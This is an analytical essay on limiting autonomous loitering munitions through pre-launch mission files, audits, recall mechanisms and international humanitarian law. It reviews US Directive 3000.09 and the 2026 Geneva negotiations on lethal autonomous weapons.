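An auditor within the state can, in principle, question the officers and see the source code and the complete mission files and logs. The main dangers are carelessness and a unit that wants to hide a mistake. A unit can't rewrite its files after a bad strike if it has already deposited them with an inspectorate outside its chain of command. Blycha and colleagues describe inquiries that fail because nobody can establish who authorised an attack, under which orders and on what data. A signed mission file would show who set the limits. Utrecht University proposed in Geneva that states should also keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned.

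Internal auditors can also look for limits set out of habit. If 500 mission files from one brigade all contain the same four-hour window, the planners are probably copying a template. A signature on a file doesn't prove careful thought any more than an operator's press of a button does, but auditors can check whether four hours made sense for each mission.

None of this reassures a rival, who has to assume that the whole government might be cheating. Rivals also have good reasons to keep mission files secret. A search area may lose its military value within days, but the library of radar signals and the required match score may stay secret for years, because an enemy could learn from them which signals a state has intercepted and how good a decoy must be.

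A state could therefore hash each part of the file separately and reveal only the boundary, the times and the cap on attacks. Gubrud and Altmann likewise expected states to reveal verified details selectively. The boundary, times and cap are the easiest parts to reveal, and outsiders can compare them with physical evidence of a strike, such as a crater. Target profiles are secret and hard to check from outside, so they would remain the weakest part of an audit between rivals.

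Cryptography might allow some checks without disclosure. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might prove that a deposited file permits no more than one hour of search without revealing which hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions zero-knowledge review of code as a possible tool. Such a proof would not show that the weapon had loaded the deposited file.

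Inspections of military bases have precedents. Altmann notes that states exchanged photographs of their weapons and data such as gun calibres and unladen weights under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document. He would add the size of uncrewed weapons to this data. Inspectors might also read the software hashes of weapons chosen at random. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for checking computer chips that also applies to weapons. If a state has altered k weapons and the inspectors examine a share p of the stock, their chance of finding at least one altered weapon is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With 50 altered weapons, a 2% sample gives a 64% chance and a 6% sample gives a 95% chance. These figures hold only if the inspectors arrive before the owner can restore the approved software.

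The political conditions for such inspections are poor. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. If two states with long experience of nuclear arms control no longer have that treaty, they are unlikely to open their drone software to each other soon.

Auditors may learn more from people than from machines. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Loading false mission files on a large scale would involve planners, technicians and launch crews, any of whom might talk. These methods work less well when the people who know are few and loyal, so a small special unit might keep the secret for a long time.

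### Tamper-resistant hardware

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that continuous monitoring of software, or functions built into hardware, might one day solve the problem of software updates made after an inspection. Aarne and Petrie examine the hardware option in detail, mainly for AI chips in data centres. A separate processor inside a sealed enclosure would check what the main chip does and could stop it from breaking agreed rules. In a weapon, such a processor could keep the firing circuit disconnected unless the mission file was signed, deposited and within agreed ceilings.

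Rivals would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect similar fears about any chip that one side supplied. One remedy is a device with two processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. The enclosure could also have two layers, one from each bloc. Independent laboratories would test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

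The two-processor design is much less attractive in a weapon than in a data centre. Either processor can lock the device, so each side would be putting a part made by its enemy into its own firing circuit. A hidden flaw in that part could disable the whole arsenal on the first day of a war. The alternative is a device that reports violations but can't prevent them. A state could then stop reporting whenever it liked. Aarne and Petrie think such an arrangement might still hold if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind.

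Cost is another obstacle. The Molniya drones in Ukraine carried computers that sell for a few hundred dollars, and a sealed enclosure with two extra processors might cost more than that. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, while a drone needs one modest chip for an hour. Even if a treaty required the sealed hardware, a state could build an unsealed version from commercial parts or replace the sealed processor in wartime. The hardware seems most plausible for expensive weapons that states hold in small, declared numbers, such as long-range anti-ship missiles.

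### Envelopes too wide to constrain anything

Suppose a mission file permits a munition with plenty of ammunition to search 10,000 square kilometres for 24 hours and attack any vehicle, with no cap on the number of attacks. The mission passes the audit because the officer signed the file, the state deposited the hash, and the log records no breach of the limits. On the exposure model's figures, the mission could still be expected to produce 2.4 wrongful attacks, compared with 0.05 for a half-hour search with the same low error rate.

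An audit that only checks whether a weapon stayed within the limits its planner recorded encourages planners to set loose limits, which are harder to exceed. The auditor also needs maximums set by someone other than the planner. These must be numbers, because "limited in time and area" could mean twenty minutes over a field or a day over a province. For example, the rules might allow each munition to search at most 25 square kilometres and attack only once, and permit only target classes from a fixed list.

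Planners could get around a ceiling on single missions by launching one munition after another. Forty-eight half-hour missions search as much ground as one 24-hour mission. A second ceiling would have to cover all the weapons that search the same district on the same day. However, successive missions let planners look at new intelligence before each launch.

The same ceiling is also too strict in some places and too loose in others. At one protected object per 100 square kilometres of open sea, a munition that searches 25 square kilometres has a one-in-four chance of meeting one. In a town with 200 per square kilometre, it would meet 5,000. A ceiling on the expected number of protected objects would match the danger better, but it relies on the planner's estimate of their density. The planner has a reason to keep that estimate low, though auditors could check the estimate afterwards against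 census data and satellite images. Separate ceilings for sea, open country and towns would be cruder but would leave less room for argument. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple rules, such as "no gas", have held better in war than complicated ones.

Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, sees no way to draw a line between the systems that states already accept and those a treaty would ban (*Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, 2026). Calling some weapons defensive doesn't help, he argues, because an autonomous air-defence system can shoot down an airliner. A ceiling on search time or number of attacks answers part of this objection, because it doesn't require anyone to sort weapons into defensive and offensive. But Kendall also insists that arms control must be enforceable, and a state can evade a numerical ceiling too, by depositing a compliant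 file and loading another, unless the weapon's battery or magazine is too small to exceed the ceiling.

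## When circumstances change after launch

The main objection to relying on pre-launch limits alone is that the situation may change after people write the mission file. A munition can then stay within every limit in an audited file and still carry out an unlawful strike. A person who approves each attack can take the change into account.

### A bus, a surrender and a ceasefire

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition to search for tanks for six hours, in open country that civilians have left. During the search, one of these things happens:

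- A school bus drives into the area and passes close to a tank.
- A tank crew surrenders.
- The two sides begin a ceasefire.

The table shows what might prevent harm in each case.

| Change | Tighter limits | On-board check | Human recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | A shorter search makes the encounter less likely | Works if the software recognises the bus | Works if someone sees the bus early enough |
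| Surrender | Little help | Unreliable | Works if someone is watching the tank |
| Ceasefire | Works if the deadline comes first | No help without an outside signal | Works for every munition that can receive the order |

Suppose civilians enter the area at random, on average once every eight hours. The chance that someone enters during a six-hour search is 53%, compared with 6% during a half-hour search. But civilians can also enter between the planners' last look at the area and the start of the search, and that gap may be long. If the last image is two hours old at launch and the flight takes 40 minutes, the chance that someone has entered by the end of a half-hour search is 33%. A mission file should therefore also limit the age of the intelligence behind it.

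An on-board check could block an attack if the camera shows a bus near the tank. It is less useful if the munition misidentifies the bus as a tank, because the check may rely on the same faulty recognition. An enemy could also park empty buses beside its tanks to block attacks.

An operator might need 15 seconds to notice the bus, decide to recall the weapon and send the command. At 50 kilometres per hour, the bus covers about 210 metres in that time. The operator can probably react in time if the bus approaches on an open road, but not if it comes out of a side street beside the tank.

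Surrender is harder to plan for, because crews often give up when they come under attack. A shorter search does little to prevent a strike on a crew that surrenders after seeing the tank beside it explode. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. Some states read a white flag as surrender, while others read it only as a wish to negotiate. A tank crew might signal surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. But if designers programmed the munition to spare tanks with reversed turrets, crews could drive that way whenever they feared drones. A radar crew can stop a Harpy's attack by switching the radar off, but a tank crew has no similar way to stop a munition that recognizes tanks by their shape.

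A person watching through a camera can often understand such signals. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths to surrender to an unarmed American drone. Its operators, on a battleship, saw them only because the drone was sending back pictures.

A ceasefire is the easiest of the three changes to handle by recall, because governments often agree on the hour in advance and one order can go to every weapon. If planners know the ceasefire hour before launch, they can set an earlier deadline. People who are out of contact can also break a ceasefire. In May 1945 the German submarine U-2336 sank two merchant ships three days after its admiral had ordered attacks to stop. The submarine had apparently not received the order.

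### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This rule directly covers the school bus. Surrender comes mainly under Article 41, which forbids attacks on people who have clearly given up the fight, if the attacker recognises this or should recognise it in the circumstances. The ceasefire is less clear, because a strike would break the agreement, but Article 57(2)(b) would apply only if destroying the tank no longer offered a military advantage.

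One view is that a commander can meet the duty by planning the attack within narrow limits. Jensen accepts that some attacks, such as a missile or a cannon shot, cannot be called back, and reads the duty as binding the attacker until launch. Robert Work argues in a paper for CNAS that a person who deliberately starts a lawful attack, within set bounds of space and time, has already exercised the judgement required. He would keep the power to intervene optional, and warns that requiring it in every case could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might harm more civilians.

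Jensen holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from its own sensors, but he doesn't think a person has to make the decision.

The opposing view is that someone must be able to intervene. The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not enough precaution by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues. *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks* (McFarland, 2022) argues that the people responsible need enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, says that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm.

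The ICRC's proposed treaty would require supervision and a means of deactivation only as far as feasible. Otherwise, it would require an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism. Such a mechanism limits how long the danger lasts, but it would not protect a bus that arrives ten minutes into the search.

Both sides accept that attackers need only take feasible precautions, but they disagree about whether an attacker may treat the choice of weapon as fixed. Nobody can recall a munition that has no receiver, so if the choice were fixed, a state could escape the duty to recall its munitions by leaving out a cheap radio. The ICRC replies that attackers must also consider precautions that a different weapon would have allowed. If a remotely operated drone could carry out the attack, the law may require them to use it.

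This seems the better reading, since a state should not be able to avoid a legal duty through the way it designs a weapon. But it does not require recall in every case. If jamming would block every communication link and the only alternative is an artillery barrage, a tightly limited munition may be the more careful choice.

The words "becomes apparent" cause a similar problem. A munition's camera may record the bus without sending the image to anyone. If only a person's knowledge counts, an army that sees less has fewer duties. Jensen's rule would partly prevent this, but only for things the software can recognise.

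### When an attack begins and how long it lasts

Many of these duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 of the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. The definition does not specify when an attack starts or ends. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), describes two ways to determine when an attack starts.

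One way to decide when an attack begins is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects it, identifies it as a possible target, or starts comparing sensor readings with its target profiles. The other way is to look for the human act that sets the violence in motion. Amended Protocol II appears to treat the placement of a mine as that act. The closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is activation, though this fits less well if the weapon starts searching only after a long flight.

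The ICRC counts each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack, but treats them all as starting when the weapon is activated. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before the weapon starts to act alone. The United States suggested in a 2019 working paper that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

If the attack begins at activation, the person who activates the weapon must already have assessed every strike it might make, and the duty to cancel covers the whole flight. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, no person is involved when the rules on attacks start to apply. The ICRC cannot accept that result, but Jensen can, because he would let a machine carry out the required analysis.

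Lawyers also disagree about how much violence counts as one attack. The Asser Institute (2024), a research centre in The Hague, gives an example from its researcher Jonathan Kwik. At noon a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander activates it again, against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting by shots gives 13 attacks, counting by targets gives eight, and counting by activations gives two. Kwik counts five, presumably because he treats the fire on the platoon as one attack and the fire on each of the tanks on separate routes as another.

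Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, argues that treating every shot as a separate attack would rule out autonomous weapons, because commanders are often said to need a legal judgement for each attack. Treating each activation as one attack would permit very extensive autonomous activity. He instead groups strikes that are close together in time and space into one attack. This gives planners a reason to keep limits tight, because a commander can assess a mission as a whole if it is small enough to count as one attack. A week-long mission across a province would contain many attacks, and the duty to verify or cancel would arise again for each one.

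### Judging proportionality for a whole class

Judging proportionality always involves a forecast, so doing it before launch is acceptable in principle. An artillery officer also compares expected harm with anticipated advantage before firing, but knows the place and time of the strike, while the user of an autonomous weapon may know only the class of target.

Suppose a munition may attack any one of ten enemy radars. Nine stand on empty hills, and the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 20 civilians. Suppose also that the commander could justify up to five civilian deaths for one radar, although the law sets no such number. If the munition is equally likely to attack any of the radars, the expected number of civilian deaths is two, which is below five. But a strike on the tenth radar would be disproportionate. The ICRC therefore requires the user to ensure that every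 possible strike is lawful, and the user can't establish that from an average.

The planner can exclude the area around a clinic. This works if the planner knows about the clinic and it stays where it is, but a field hospital may move.

The military advantage also changes. Destroying a radar at 05:50 may protect aircraft that arrive for a raid at 06:00, but destroying it at 07:00 may achieve little. If the commander could justify five deaths before the raid and only one after it, the mission should end with the raid, or the planner should apply the limit of one death throughout.

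The ICRC lists ten states, among them Britain, France and Germany, that assess military advantage over the whole of an attack rather than strike by strike. It accepts this approach where an army launches munitions at radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The advantage of each strike is then what it contributes to that attack. But the ICRC insists that the larger attack be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise a commander could justify civilian deaths in a single strike by weighing them against victory in the whole war.

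Jensen sees no legal bar to a weapon that assesses proportionality itself, if it can do so adequately. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report the opposing view that deciding whether harm is "excessive" is a value judgement, which nobody can turn into a formula. A weapon that disengages whenever it predicts any civilian harm would avoid this dispute, but that rule is stricter than the law requires.

A commander can most safely judge a whole class of strikes in advance when almost no civilian harm is likely anywhere within the limits set before launch. Even a modest military advantage would then justify each strike, so changes in that advantage after launch matter less. In a city, the commander would also have to foresee indirect harm, such as a hospital losing power, which may depend on what other attacks have already damaged.

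### Who is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make such mistakes. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict which one the weapon would choose. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

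Under pre-launch limits, a named officer signs the mission file and answers for every strike it permits, including those the officer did not intend. Work similarly argues in his CNAS paper that people must take responsibility for any uncertainty about an attack's outcome. Jensen denies that there is a responsibility gap. He reads Article 57 as covering senior commanders, and would also hold responsible those who develop, review and approve the weapon.

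A signature may identify someone who is not at fault. In the fictional strike on the bulldozer, testers had never jammed the munition's satellite signals long enough to reveal the navigation error. The officer who signed the file had no reason to suspect the error. Most war crimes require intent, so a criminal court might convict neither the officer nor the testers. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also report a fear that when many people share responsibility, none of them is fully responsible.

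Jensen cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms, which are more flexible than criminal law. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation. But SIPRI (2022) noted that the policy debate had paid little attention to how people would be held responsible for violations in practice.

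A defective artillery shell can also kill civilians without anyone deserving punishment, and that is hardly a reason to ban artillery. Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons whose behaviour their users cannot foresee. It is much weaker against a munition that can attack only one kind of object, in a small area, for twenty minutes, because the officer can foresee most of what might go wrong and can fairly be blamed for accepting an unreasonable risk.

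### Dignity and mercy

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) shares Maya Brehm's objection to reducing people to sensor data and calls the practice a violation of human dignity. It adds that weapons that do this could discriminate by age, gender or race, through deliberate programming or biased algorithms. Tighter limits on area and time only reduce the number of people a weapon can kill in this way, so they don't answer the objection about dignity. A ban on target profiles that represent people answers it more directly.

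Even under such a ban, a weapon that attacks tanks would kill their crews. A defender of the ban can reply that crews are in danger because of their vehicle, which they can leave, while a soldier targeted because his body matches a profile has no such option. The difference is real, but it doesn't help a crew that doesn't know a munition is overhead.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules on hostilities better than people do. One possible reason for this position is that soldiers can show mercy. The law usually allows a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy, but some soldiers would refuse. Once an army has launched a munition with fixed limits and no communications link, nobody can decide to spare such an enemy.

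Supporters reply that people also kill out of fear or revenge. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons would reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental state or by "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". Critics see those attitudes as a reason to keep a person involved. Neither argument establishes how often soldiers show mercy, or how often they commit crimes that a machine would not.

Human Rights Watch also relies on the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in situations that treaties don't cover. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, the organisation argues that humanity requires compassion, which machines lack. They also report the reply that opinion surveys give conflicting results and that it is hard to establish whose conscience counts. Masahiro Kurosaki, a legal scholar whom Jensen cites, thinks the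 clause could even support the use of autonomous weapons if they spared more civilians.

### The comparison with artillery

Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, yet armies use artillery lawfully. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who say projectile weapons have had this feature since the first rock was thrown in anger. Supporters can therefore ask why a munition that at least checks what it hits should face stricter legal requirements than a shell.

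The main difference between a shell and an autonomous weapon that searches for targets is the time between launch and impact. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away lands in about a minute, so an officer who has just looked at the target can reasonably assume that little will change before it lands. If civilians enter an area once every eight hours on average, the chance that someone arrives is about 0.2% during the shell's flight and 53% during a six-hour search.

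The gunner also chooses where the shell lands. A bus two kilometres from the aiming point is almost certainly safe from the shell, but a searching munition may fly over it and mistake it for a target. No one can recall a shell, but a munition that flies for hours could carry a receiver, so its designers decide whether it can be recalled.

In other respects, the autonomous weapon compares well. If the tank drives away and a bus stops in its place, the shell hits the bus, whereas the munition may detect that the tank has gone. Unguided weapons can also miss badly. Work notes that half the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than a kilometre from their targets.

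A mine is a closer parallel than a shell to a munition that searches for hours, because its surroundings trigger it long after the person who activated it has left. States regulate mines differently from shells. For some mines, Amended Protocol II requires fences, monitoring or limits on how long they can function, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that a person's presence sets off. Human Rights Watch points out that the treaty does not cover mines that a soldier detonates by remote control.

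How closely an autonomous munition resembles an artillery shell therefore depends on the limits set before launch. It is much like a shell if it may search a small field for one minute, just after someone has looked at the field, but more like a moving minefield if it may search a district for six hours.

### Adding recall to the limits

Designers can build a recall in two ways. With a stop order, the munition continues until it receives the order or reaches the deadline in the file. With a renewable permission, it stops attacking unless it regularly receives a new permission, and no permission can extend its mission beyond that deadline.

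Suppose 100 munitions are searching for targets when a ceasefire begins, and jamming has cut off 30 of them. A stop order reaches the other 70, but those 30 may go on attacking until their deadlines, perhaps for hours. If each munition instead needs new permission every 20 minutes to keep operating, all 100 stop within 20 minutes after operators stop sending it. But the same jamming would also stop 30 munitions during ordinary fighting, when the army wants them to continue. An army might accept that loss while ceasefire talks are under way or civilians are returning, and use stop orders at other times.

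The munition only has to receive these messages, so they need not reveal its position. Recalling it after a local change is harder, because someone needs a current picture of the area. That picture could come from another drone, an observer on the ground or the munition itself, which would then have to transmit. One operator watching 20 munitions may also not notice the bus in time. Commanders could launch fewer at once, but would then find fewer targets.

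The mission file could also tie the limits to the quality of the link. For example, it might allow a six-hour search while an operator has a live picture, but only ten more minutes after the operator loses it. If civilians arrive once every eight hours on average, the chance that someone enters unseen during those ten minutes is about 2%. An enemy could still end the mission early by jamming the link, but the munition would have ten minutes to attack a target it had already found.

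## What states require and what they have declined to require

No treaty sets how long an autonomous weapon may search, how far it may range or how many attacks it may make. The United States has a written policy that covers time and area but gives no numbers. In Geneva, governments spent three years on a text that at one stage named limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, but they had dropped some of its strictest clauses by the end.

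### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version in January 2023. The 2023 version requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

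Under the American rule, a munition that is about to attack when its permitted time runs out may request an operator's approval to continue, but it has to stop if an enemy has jammed its radio link. For a weapon that nobody can reach, the rule therefore works much like the deadline in a mission file.

The directive lets the commander decide the size of the limits. A commander who intends a weapon to search a province for a week complies as fully as one who intends it to search a field for twenty minutes. The directive also does not mention a cap on the number of attacks, although a cap could count among the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that a weapon must respect.

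Three senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, they must verify that the design meets the rule on time and area. In the second, they examine test results, training, cybersecurity and the legal review, and verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety requirement, but it means that approved American weapons must be easy to change, which makes software inspections between rivals unreliable. The department requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those it approved.

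The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the general testing requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make its reviews transparent and to use waivers sparingly. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in American drone strikes.

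Under the directive, relevant staff must be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources and explain how they work. Traceability is also one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. The auditors are the Pentagon's own staff, so a foreign government or a victim's family gains no access. Even so, the Pentagon has asked its own forces for traceability and explainability, which governments later left out of the Geneva report.

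The 2023 wording may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, still described the update as pending. By then a Senate committee had also approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though the committee's vote did not make them law.

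The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but also to ensure that the AI they adopt is controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A munition that nobody can contact after launch fits that definition poorly, unless the department counts an on-board monitor as taking the corrective action.

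### What other governments want to limit

Other governments gave their views on the same limits in Geneva on 1 September 2026, in a debate that the United Nations (2026) transcribed by speech recognition. These were negotiating positions, and a government's instructions to its own forces may be stricter or looser.

China said human control was the central issue, yet it wanted to delete duration and geographical scope from the list of limits and keep only the types of target. Its delegate argued that an attack is lawful if it meets the principles of distinction and precautions, and that forces can meet them differently in different battles. That is true but incomplete. The type of target is the limit that an on-board monitor enforces least reliably and that outsiders find hardest to check, whereas duration and geographical scope can be tested with a clock, a map and the location of a crater.

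Israel relies on pre-launch limits more openly. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. But Israel did not want the text to require anyone to set particular limits, and asked for the list to be introduced by saying that measures of control "can include, where appropriate" the items on it.

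The United States was stricter on one point than its general opposition to new rules would suggest. The draft called for measures so that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects. The American delegate found this too weak, because the law requires people actually to limit the effects where necessary. He named three measures that the law on attacks always demands:

- use of the weapon within a responsible chain of command;
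- an assessment of its expected effects, including harm to civilians;
- steps to limit that harm.

He listed restrictions on duration and area among the possible steps. How thorough an assessment must be depends on what is feasible given, for example, the time available. He thought other measures, such as self-destruction or intervention during flight, are sometimes not feasible.

Britain stressed that people make the legal judgement and the limits put it into effect. On this view, whether the limits carry out that judgement matters more than whether someone watches the weapon.

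### What happened to each clause

The group's 2023 report had already recommended that states, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group's chair from 2024, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists versions of this text from 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, drafts of the final report from 7 July and 3 September, and the final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

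The December version was the fullest on pre-launch limits. In paragraph 7 of its third section, the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that states should take these measures, among others:

- restrict the scale of the operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" (point B);
- ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time (point C);
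- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself, or both (point D);
- limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects (point E).

None of the four points contained a number. The delegates had also agreed that nothing was final until everything was.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the June draft with the final report, which became public on 14 September. The last column of the table is based on that comparison. "No deletion reported" means only that the article does not list the provision among those removed, so its wording may still have changed.

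| Provision | December 2025 | June to 1 September 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration and area | Present | Present on 1 September | No deletion reported |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Present | In the June draft, gone by 1 September | Absent |
| No major change to mission parameters without a human | Present | Present, reworded | Reported absent, but Türkiye's statement raises a doubt |
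| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Present | Present on 1 September | No deletion reported |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Present | Not a separate measure on 1 September | No return reported |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Present | Present in June | Absent |
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Present, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Present in June | Absent |
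| Legal review of modified weapons | Present | Present in June | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Present in June | Absent |

The list of measures was in paragraph 38 on 1 September and seems to have become paragraph 36 when the chair renumbered the text. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said a few hours before the adoption that a weapon could still act autonomously under paragraph 36D if it stayed within "mission parameters" that a person had already authorised, and gave self-protection and navigation as examples. The remark makes little sense unless 36D still dealt with mission parameters that afternoon.

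The delegates may have deleted the clause that evening, since they still had to finish the report. But Türkiye based its statement on paragraphs it described as already agreed, which makes a late deletion less likely. Alternatively, 36D may still mention mission parameters but no longer require a person to carry out or approve major changes. That would fit both accounts, because Hankyoreh 21 reports the loss of that requirement, and Türkiye's remark concerns only what a weapon may do within parameters people have already set.

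The difference matters for control before launch. If a weapon is allowed to widen its own search area, a commander or an auditor can no longer tell from the boundary in the mission file where it might attack.

### Arguments over the number of attacks and mission parameters

By 1 September the chair had removed the number of attacks from the list. Denmark welcomed this. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number, but wanted it back as practical guidance. Norway had in mind a weapon that may make a few attacks before it needs a new authorisation, so that its actions stay close to what its commander intended. Nigeria called the cap "a concrete and important operational safeguard". The ICRC also asked for the cap to be restored and denied that it was redundant.

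A cap matters mainly when a fault makes a weapon fire at everything, so the deletion removed an easily applied safeguard against a rare but severe failure. A state can still adopt a cap, and the law may require one in a particular attack.

The clause on mission parameters met stronger resistance. The version that delegates debated allowed only a human to execute or authorise a substantial change to those parameters. Israel objected that lawful updates may take place without human intervention during the operation, within legal and technical constraints that people have defined in advance. It wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. China feared that the clause might lead to constant human control throughout an operation. The United States called the clause problematic practically and legally.

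Israel was right that a weapon needs some freedom to adapt. A munition may have to fly around a storm or search the northern half of its area before the southern half, but neither changes its limits if people have approved the whole area. The word "substantially" also left room for minor adjustments.

Israel's alternative would make an audit much harder. If a mission file allows one hour of search and the munition extends it to two, an inspector can compare the two figures in a minute. To decide whether the extension violated IHL, however, the inspector would need to know what the munition could have encountered in the second hour, what harm its commander should have expected, and what military advantage the attack offered.

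Belgium had the opposite worry, that the clause was too loose, because someone at the manufacturer could approve a change the weapon proposed. Belgium wanted the approval to come from "a human operating the system". That wording would close the gap in responsibility, though it would also exclude a commander who has authority over the attack but is not operating the weapon.

### Whether users must be able to anticipate the effects

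The June draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel wanted to keep only the part about limiting effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require the effects of the weapon itself to be foreseeable for its use to be lawful. The United States objected that the ban duplicated another clause that allowed states to use these weapons only in accordance with international law.

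Austria replied that the ban had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing duties. Spain, with Panama's support, refused to accept the removal of so many clauses after three years of talks.

Israel's reading of the law on civilian harm is fair, since commanders have never had to predict an attack perfectly. But the draft asked only for as much anticipation as IHL already requires. A commander who has no idea what a weapon might hit can't reasonably estimate the harm. The American objection is harder to answer, because a clause that only repeats existing law adds no duty. Such a clause could still have clarified for commanders and weapon designers how the general law applies to a weapon that finds its own targets.

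### Predictability, traceability and explainability

These terms were in the text only briefly. The December version called on states to test their weapons and to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities and limits, but it used none of the terms. By June the draft required states to be able, to a sufficient degree, to predict, trust, trace and explain how a weapon operates.

On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. Hankyoreh 21 reports that a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Traceability would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability would mean understanding them.

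Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for a system that learns. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that a weapon still had to be predictable. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks. Its delegate said that if people understand how a system reaches its results, they can identify bias, judge its consequences and take steps to reduce it.

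A United Nations (2026) transcript of another session records possible compromises. Australia was willing to accept the terms with a qualifier such as "adequately". Britain agreed with the usual technical meaning of traceability, the ability to reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, but thought that referring only to explainability would be clearer.

Türkiye's objection was a good argument against demanding perfect predictability, but it does not apply to traceability, because a weapon can behave in ways nobody expected and still keep a complete log. In the fictional strike on the bulldozer, the navigation error was visible in the log even though nobody could fully explain why the recognition software mistook the bulldozer for a tank. A duty to keep such records would have been much easier to define than a duty to build an explainable classifier, and the negotiators could have separated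 the two. According to Hankyoreh 21, none of these terms appears in the final report. Moon Ah-young, who heads the South Korean peace organisation PEACEMOMO and watched the talks, told the magazine that it will now be harder to trace what went wrong after an accident.

### When a weapon must shut down

The draft still required deactivation "in a timely manner" as of 1 September, but the United States wanted a different test. Its delegate said that IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long weapons may operate. Following Amended Protocol II, the treaty on landmines, he proposed that states neutralize or deactivate a weapon, to the extent feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated.

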